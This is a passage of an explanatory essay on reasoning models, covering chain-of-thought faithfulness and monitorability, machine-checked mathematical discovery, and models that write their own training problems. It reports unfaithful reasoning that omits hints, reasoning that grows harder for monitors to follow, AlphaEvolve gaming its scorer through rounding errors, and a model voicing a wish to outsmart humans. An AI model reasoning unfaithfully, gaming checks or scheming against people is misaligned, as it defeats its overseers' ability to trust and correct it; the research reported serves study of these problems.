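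DeepSeek warns that this style may invite unwarranted trust. It says the lifelike reasoning mainly reflects its developers' choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. Subbarao Kambhampati, the Nature reviewer, and his group go further, arguing in a position paper that researchers should stop treating these intermediate tokens as traces of thinking at all (described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

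### Readable reasoning can still mislead

A chain of thought can be easy to read and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. Someone who read only one of the arguments might find nothing wrong with it.

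*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two properties people need in a chain of thought. It is causally important if the model used it to reach the answer, and verifiable if it contains enough for someone else to reach the same answer. Reasoning that switches between Chinese and English can be causally important but hard for most people to check, while a tidy English explanation can be verifiable even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Quanta Magazine reports one study in which removing half the reasoning barely affected a model's performance.

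The answer users see may leave out even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared reasoning with final answers in open models and found that the reasoning often acknowledged a hint in the prompt when the answer did not. The paper hypothesizes that rewarding only the outcome causes this.

R1's rewriting stage and language reward made its reasoning more readable, but neither tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that adding a reward for verifiability and causal importance improved both without lowering accuracy or using expert-written reasoning.

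### Who can follow the reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could make use of a stronger model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They gave two small models progressively longer parts of each chain and averaged how often the small models then reached the right answer. The table shows eight of the 12:

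| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.39) between accuracy and usefulness, which hardly changed when they controlled for length. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, too weak to establish a trend from so few models. The two GPT-OSS models fit the claim that stronger models leave out steps weaker ones need, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 are among both the most accurate and the most useful.

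*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) fine-tuned models on several kinds of reasoning and asked people to rate each kind. R1's raw reasoning produced the most accurate models, but people rated it the least predictable, the least comprehensible and the most demanding to read. Summaries of it were easier to understand but worse for training. Correct reasoning generated by an algorithm was the easiest for people to understand and improved the models least.

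DeepSeek's repair improved the language and tone of R1's reasoning, but reasoning that runs to thousands of words is still hard to follow. R1's was long and repetitive enough to tire people, though the extra steps may be what helps another model.

### Does better reasoning require stranger language?

Mixing two human languages is a mild problem compared with inventing new usage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found fragments such as "Ear illusions" in the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce the passage and argue that reinforcement learning on answers alone makes such language possible. They define a model's language drift as its average divergence from human writing:

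drift = E_x [ Σ_{z,y} P_human(z,y|x) log( P_human(z,y|x) / π(z,y|x) ) ]

where π is the model's policy. This is the same kind of divergence that AlphaStar's developers used to keep their program close to human play. Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning can continue to raise the reward while drift grows without limit. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples set a limit, because a model that drifts too far from human writing predicts them badly. These results show how much drift each method allows, not how much will occur.

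They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that it may be impossible to keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because its definition of drift counts the answer y as well as the reasoning z. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that reasons in exactly the same words but is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of 0.37. At 99.9999%, its drift is 1.06, and it keeps growing as errors become rarer, even though the reasoning stays readable.

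Sullivan and Koller recognise that all the drift can come from the answers. They reply that on a problem people nearly always get wrong, a model that wrote the usual human reasoning and then gave the right answer must be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead write a correct argument that people had not thought of but could follow. The paper includes no experiment on this claim.

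Its experiments compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models in both ways on grade-school mathematics problems, with five runs for each. Three other models then tried to guess the answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. A negative legibility difference in the table means that reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow:

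| Base model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, since the base models tended to carry on and invent further questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. The results fit that conclusion, but they cover only three models, and the task was familiar to only one of them. A low starting score also doesn't prove that the later behaviour was new, as the pass@k studies show.

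Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement-learning runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models from separate fine-tuning runs. This resembles Hanabi, where each self-play run developed its own conventions. If the same thing happens in large models, a second model trained on the same problems might be a poor monitor of the first.

### Useful code or by-product

Strange text would be more worrying if models used it to reason, because removing it would then reduce performance. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* describes attempts to produce useful but unreadable reasoning in small models trained on R1's outputs. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 and rewarded more varied output, words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared in the middle of sensible solutions. Accuracy held steady or rose, and the model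 did not seem to use these words. At a temperature of 1.3, few or none appeared.

The researchers also tried rewarding a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The model often solved the problem in clear language and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, which earned the reward without changing the solution. Strict length limits did not produce a private shorthand either. In one run, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the remaining reasoning was generally legible.

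These results favour the by-product explanation, though the models were small and some of the training conditions were unrealistic. A commenter on the post suggested that the two explanations may apply at different times. Nonsense that first appears by accident could later become useful, because a model that sometimes uses it would earn slightly more reward than one that never does.

A much larger model benefited slightly from writing text with no apparent connection to the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B to write filler before answering arithmetic questions. After about 30 steps, the filler had settled into the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. For four-digit multiplication, it raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.07%, but hardly changed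 accuracy on a single attempt. The researchers speculate that the filler lets the model consider more candidate answers internally.

Models can also use text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment in which models compressed text into an illegible form and could still work from it with little loss, but those models used this code because a prompt told them to. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* adds that the strange reasoning seen in OpenAI's models is difficult to reproduce in open models, and that language models are imperfect judges of it.

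OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra's architecture also changed, so training on outcomes may not be the cause.

### Readable examples and later translation

Developers can also try to train a model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found that solutions that were easier for small models to check were also easier for people to check. But the model that wrote them solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone, a loss the paper calls a "legibility tax".

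*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the tax by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. DeepSeek-V3 similarly rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning, but R1 then had to learn to reason in the rewritten style. The translator can make a solution easier to check, but it can't guarantee that the solution describes how the first model found the answer.

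R1's readable outputs became starting examples for other models, beginning with the six Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on them. It is harder to tell whether the developers of leading proprietary models still begin with readable examples. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because users can see only summaries of their reasoning. Commenters on the online essay *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about whether Anthropic's models reason in clear English because training pushed them to or because language doesn't drift much by default. Readable output is consistent with both explanations, so outsiders can't tell which is right without the developers' training records.

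## Mathematics and algorithm discovery: proofs and programs checked by machine

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's mathematics questions because a program could not easily check them. But a program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. It can also test and time code. Since 2022, researchers have used such checks to build systems that prove theorems and find faster algorithms. Some of these systems were built without any human examples.

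### What a checker supplies

A board game gives a learner a fixed set of moves, a definite result and, in self-play, an opponent of about its own strength. Most of mathematics has none of these. A mathematician can introduce any new definition, may work for years without a result, and may find that an open problem is far too hard.

Like a game, a proof in Lean has moves and a definite result. To prove that the sum of two even numbers m and n is even, a user gives Lean a series of commands called tactics. One tactic writes m as 2a and n as 2b, so it remains to show that 2a + 2b is twice some whole number. The next supplies a + b as that number, and a third does the algebra. Lean checks each tactic and displays what is left to prove. But a tactic can contain any formula, so the choice of moves is unlimited. A failed attempt also reveals little, because the statement may be false or the proof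 may need only one more step.

Measuring a program's speed or score also gives partial credit, since a program can be slightly better than the last one. Neither kind of check provides an opponent, so developers need another source of problems of the right difficulty.

### AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a game

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the answer (for example, c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂). In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

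- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Additions then give the entries of the answer, such as c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the saving grows each time the method is applied. Applying it twice reduces the multiplications needed for 4×4 matrices from 64 to 49, and applying it ten times reduces those for 1,024×1,024 matrices from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

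DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) looked for such shortcuts with a method based on AlphaZero's. It treated the search as a single-player game, which for 2×2 matrices works as follows:

1. The board is a 4×4×4 table. The entry for a_i, b_j and c_k is 1 if the product a_i b_j belongs in c_k, and 0 otherwise, so the game starts with eight 1s.
2. A move consists of three lists of four small whole numbers, u, v and w. It stands for one multiplication, in which u and v say how to combine the entries of each matrix and w says where to add the product.
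3. The program subtracts u_i v_j w_k from every entry of the table.
4. Each move costs one point, and the game ends when every entry is zero. A program that runs out of moves pays a further penalty for what is left.

The usual method scores −8 and Strassen's scores −7. Strassen's moves are hard to find because some of them seem to make the position worse. The move for m₃, which goes into c₁₂ and c₂₂, clears one of the eight 1s but puts a 1 or −1 in three places that held 0, so the table then has ten non-zero entries. With whole numbers from −2 to 2, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, ways to fill in a move's three lists, and larger matrices allow far more.

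AlphaTensor did not learn from human algorithms. A puzzle is easy to create from its solution, so the developers chose random moves, added up the corresponding tables, and trained the network to recover the moves from the total. These synthetic examples served the same purpose as the human games in AlphaGo's training, and AlphaTensor's own games supplied the rest of its training data. *OpenTensor* (Sun and Li, 2024), which reproduced the system, used the same kind of examples.

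According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and the best known method for 3×3 matrices, which uses 23 multiplications, and led to improvements for more than 70 larger sizes. When its developers included running time on a particular chip in the reward, it found methods suited to that chip. Its best-known result multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced AlphaTensor's method for 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic from 96 multiplications to 95. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) points out that AlphaTensor trained for a week on 64 TPUs, and that its developers gave no estimate of how long the trained program had to run to find its results.

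### AlphaDev: shorter sorting programs

AlphaDev, which Mankowitz and colleagues described in Nature in 2023, applied a similar method to the short routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Each move adds one processor instruction, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. The checker can test every case, because the behavior of a routine that only compares and moves numbers depends on their order, and three numbers have just 13 possible orders, counting ties.

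AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human program its developers compared it with. The human program computed the smallest of A, B and C after an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so it only needed to compute the smaller of A and B. A programmer can follow this reasoning in a minute, though AlphaDev found the shortcut without ever having seen human code.

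The sorting routines found by DeepMind's AlphaDev went into a standard library for the C++ programming language. They were up to 70% faster for short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. Cassio Neri soon published a better routine for three numbers in a note, *Shorter and Faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, so AlphaDev had not found the best possible program.

### AlphaGeometry: theorems generated by computer

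AlphaGeometry (Trinh and colleagues, 2024) combined a program that applies known rules of geometry with a small language model that suggests extra points to draw. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side, because a line from there to the opposite corner divides the triangle into two matching ones. The rules can't produce the midpoint because they only apply to points already in the figure.

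Contest solutions contain many such constructions, but few are available in a form that a program can check, so the researchers generated random figures. The rule-based program deduced everything it could about each figure and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. When a proof used a point that the conclusion didn't mention, leaving that point out of the problem made it an extra construction for the model to learn. The process yielded about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which about nine million needed extra points. The model trained only on these, so the human knowledge behind it consisted of the rules and the language for describing figures.

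The rules alone solved 14 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and adding the language model raised this to 25. The best earlier program the researchers tested, which used Wu's method to turn geometry into algebra, solved 10. Sinha and colleagues later found that this comparison understated Wu's method. In their tests it solved 15 problems alone, 21 with older rule-based methods, and 27 with AlphaGeometry. The learned model therefore added less to existing methods than the original comparison suggested.

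Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who examined some of the solutions, called them both checkable and clean because they use angles and similar triangles, as students do. They are often much longer than a student's because every small deduction is a separate step.

### AlphaProof: reinforcement learning in Lean

AlphaProof kept more human data. Hubert and colleagues describe its training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which appeared in Nature in November 2025:

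1. They pretrained a network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
2. They fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have written in Lean.
3. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but an inaccurate statement is still a usable problem, because Lean checks only the formal version.
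4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements using tree search, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted.

Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split a proof into several parts, all of which must be proved. AlphaProof's search therefore scored such a position by its hardest part.

When this search failed to solve a problem, the system generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trained on them before returning to the original. Some variants were easy enough to solve at once and others became solvable as the network improved, so they worked somewhat like an opponent of matching strength in self-play.

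At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the five that were not about geometry. One was the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of this extra training. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. Contestants get nine hours over two days for all six problems, so the result does not show that the system could have competed on equal terms.

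### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models that propose programs

FunSearch (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2023) used a language model pretrained on human text and code. People wrote the outline of a program and a scoring function. The model generated a new version of one key function from two earlier ones, and a computer scored it. The system kept the good versions for later prompts, so the collection of programs improved while the model's weights stayed fixed.

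FunSearch's best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which generalises the question of how many cards from the game SET can lie on a table without any three forming a valid set. The game has 81 cards with four features each, and the answer is 20. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and FunSearch found a collection of 512 with no valid set. The previous record was 496.

The output was a short program that builds the collection, rather than a list of 512 cards. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician and co-author, said of such programs, "When I study them, I learn something." In a related problem, the researchers noticed from the code that good solutions treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They limited the search to solutions with that symmetry and improved a bound that applies in very high dimensions.

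AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to whole programs, with Google's Gemini models proposing the changes. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. Shmuel Winograd had reached 48 in 1968, but his method assumes that ab = ba, which fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can't be applied repeatedly. In June 2025 Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a version of AlphaEvolve's method that doesn't need complex numbers. AlphaEvolve also raised a bound in a problem about the sums and differences of sets from 1.1446 to 1.1584, but Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.173 in the same month that DeepMind announced the result.

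AlphaEvolve's programs are readable, but in the matrix case the program was a numerical search procedure that found a method in the form of a table of coefficients. Reading the procedure doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough. The scoring program also has to be written carefully. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, it sometimes raised its score by exploiting rounding errors or other gaps in the check, much as language models exploit a learned reward.

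In November 2026 OpenAI claimed to have found the exact limit on the efficiency of matrix multiplication, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian report on a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

### The results of 2026

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the IMO's gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in English. The best-known results of 2026 came from the same kind of model:

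| 2026 | Result | Found by | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | General-purpose OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians |
| August | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | Early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Lean |
| September | Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | Unreleased OpenAI model | Lean, though the written proof differs |
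| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results | Unreleased OpenAI model | Lean for about 42% of main results |
| 26 October | Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI system | Lean; expert review pending on 7 November |
| 26 October | Existence of Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI system | Proof withheld |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Several Lean checkers |

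The unit-distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model found a family of arrangements with more such pairs than the grid-like ones that most mathematicians had believed were essentially the best. OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a special search procedure.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The result shows that a smooth force can push a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the successful group included about 10,000 agents, or copies of the model working at the same time. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version.

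For the October manuscripts, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from a fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each of the 372 groups came from one problem, fewer than one problem in ten produced a published result. But the model may have solved more, because OpenAI published only what it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed on.

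Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and the two that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The 42% figure for Lean comes from the project's own repository, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some unformalised proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

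### Whether any leading system does without human text

All the systems behind these results appear to rely on human text. Claude and OpenAI's models are language models, and OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the internet while they worked on Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach the agents used. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used it on a related problem, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted it after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies having seen their work. It says anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

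One of the August results, on packing balls in 1,000 or more dimensions, depends on an argument that the mathematician Miller and a collaborator published in 2016. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own.

Reinforcement learning probably also contributed a great deal, since a proof that passes or fails gives a clear reward, as TechSpot explains. But the companies have not published how they trained these models, so outsiders can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the text the models learned from. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev remain the clearest cases of discovery without human examples, and both worked on problems that their developers could turn into a game with a precise score.

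### What a Lean check covers

Lean checks that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check the English paper published with the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the proof even though the written argument was wrong.

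They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. To bound the first m derivatives of one function, a lemma in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses m + 5 and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere the two versions use different arguments to reach different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean check is no evidence that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

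Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical writing faithfully in every case. People can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version, as this team did.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Here too the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it still refutes the hypothesis. On 7 November experts had not yet given a verdict on the result, as the title of *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) indicates. OpenAI has not released its 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof, because a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced first.

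Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, can't have a mismatch of this kind because he published no English version. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof within a day. If the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the proof can be wrong only if all of those checkers have unnoticed bugs. The statement is short enough for people to check.

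### What mathematicians said on reading the proofs

Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines, or about 250,000 pages. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote his own proof of the hypothesis without AI.

Opinions of the October manuscripts varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. A mathematician in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor.

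Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says that the AI proofs she has examined make their ideas hard to find, because developers train the models to find answers and not to help people understand them. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays her comments from the Guardian, also gives two examples from Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney. In July Alpöge used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. Mathematicians quickly understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A huge advance on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of 1s and −1s with special properties, followed a month later, but nothing in it indicated how it had been found.

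A short program or a single counterexample is easier to study than a long proof, whether or not the system that produced it learned from human text. AlphaDev used no human text, and its shortcut takes a minute to understand. The models behind the October manuscripts were trained on a great deal of human mathematics and still produced papers that experts could not follow. A Lean check gives a clear proof no more reward than an obscure one.

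People can sometimes simplify a proof afterwards. One October manuscript claims that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would have contradicted what mathematicians expect of prime numbers, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians published a series of simpler versions within weeks. Ben Green of Oxford worked out an elegant one in conversation with Astra, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, reduced the proof to three pages with the help of Astra and Claude. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, generally asks a model to explain the main idea of an AI paper instead of reading it directly, then fills in the details himself.

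This has not yet been possible with some other proofs. According to AiF's *Математики оказались в сложном положении из-за ИИ*, the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had made his own work easier, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

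## Systems that write their own training problems

R1-Zero trained on a fixed set of questions and answers that people supplied. AlphaProof added machine-generated variants of the problems it could not yet solve. Other researchers have tried to eliminate human-written problems from this stage of training by having the language model write its own.

### One model as problem writer and solver

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to both propose and solve problems. Each problem has three parts: a short Python program, an input, and the output the program produces from it. A typical round works as follows:

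1. As proposer, the model sees a few earlier problems and writes a different program, with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program, which fixes the correct output. The system discards programs that crash, use banned packages or give different results when run twice.
3. As solver, the same model receives part of the problem and has to supply the rest.
4. Python checks the answer, and training updates the model in both roles.

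Suppose the program adds the two smallest numbers in a list, and the input is [5, 2, 9], so the output is 7. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces 7, so [3, 4] also counts as correct. In an induction task, it gets several inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on examples it wasn't given.

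Zhao and colleagues started the model with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say it could have started without any. But they chose the three kinds of task and wrote detailed instructions for the proposer.

### The reward for a good problem

The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1; otherwise 1 − r̄

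The proposer gets no reward if the solver always fails, because the problem may be too hard to learn from, or if the solver always succeeds, because the problem is too easy. A solve rate of 0.25 gives a reward of 0.75, and an invalid problem gives −1.

The formula seems to favour problems that are almost impossible, but the solver makes only a limited number of attempts at each. If its true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

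(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

With eight attempts per problem, the expected reward is 0.07 for a problem the solver gets right 1% of the time, 0.65 at 25%, 0.50 at 50% and 0.10 at 90%. It is highest for problems the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

Training the proposer mattered less than one might expect from this design. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method raised the average score on coding and mathematics tests from 39.8% to 46.8%. When the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the model for new problems, the score still reached 45.4%. It was lower still, at 43.8%, when the proposer no longer saw earlier examples for two of the three kinds of task.

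### Results against human-written problems

The best 7-billion-parameter version averaged 50.4%, which was 1.8 percentage points above the best earlier model of that size trained on human-written problems. But those two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5. Comparing models with the same starting point gives a less clear result:

| Starting model | Before training | After training on human-written problems | After Absolute Zero |
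|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 48.6% (Open-Reasoner-Zero, 57,000 problems); 46.3% (SimpleRL-Zoo, 8,500) | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2% | 44.3% (AceCoder-Rule, 22,000) | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 20.5% (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 19.2% |

Training on the larger set of human-written problems gave a better result than Absolute Zero when both started from the general Qwen model. Human-written problems also did slightly better with Llama. Absolute Zero had a clear lead only when it started from the coding model, and most of that lead came from mathematics, which AceCoder's training did not cover. In coding alone, Absolute Zero scored 61.6% and AceCoder 60.0%.

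The tests are also small, and each model answered every question only once. One more correct answer on an AIME exam adds almost 0.3 points to the overall average, so a lead of 1.8 points amounts to about six more correct AIME answers. Some of the improvement may come from abilities the models already had, since training with random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores on an older mathematics test. The gains did grow with the size of the coding model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to about 13 at 14 billion.

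### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of the Llama run, the model wrote in its plan for a new problem that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several worrying chains of thought from the Llama model and conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

Part of the wording probably comes from the proposer's instructions, which were to write a program whose output would be hard to work out, as an IQ test for a "test subject". Zhao and colleagues don't report how often such passages appeared or whether they affected the model's answers. Still, when a model writes thousands of its own problems, developers no longer choose what it practises on, so they would have to monitor the problems as well as the solutions. The paper also includes a solution that switches into Chinese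 partway through, as R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes did.

### R-Zero: the majority answer as the label

Running a program gives the right answer to a coding problem, but most questions in ordinary language can't be checked this way. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the model's own answers instead. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), it makes two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) explains that the Solver's most common answer to each question becomes the training label, and that the Challenger gets the highest reward for questions at the edge of the Solver's ability.

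Training on the Solver's most common answer can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the right answer is 15, and the Solver answers a question 16 times. Seven answers are 12, five are 15 and the other four are all different. The label is then 12, so training makes the seven wrong answers more likely and the five right ones less likely. As with the chess models that imitated weak players, voting helps only when mistakes are scattered. R-Zero's reward also steers the Challenger towards questions on which the Solver is unsure, where the most common answer is least reliable.

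### SPIRAL: language games

A game avoids wrong labels because its rules determine the winner. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play against themselves at noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move.

The researchers then tested the models on mathematics and general reasoning, which the games did not cover. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%. Imitating 25,000 game records raised it to only 39.7%, but those records came from a larger Qwen model, not from human players. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained just two points from self-play.

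Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values. Models can't learn much mathematics from games this small, so the training probably improved their use of what they had already learned.

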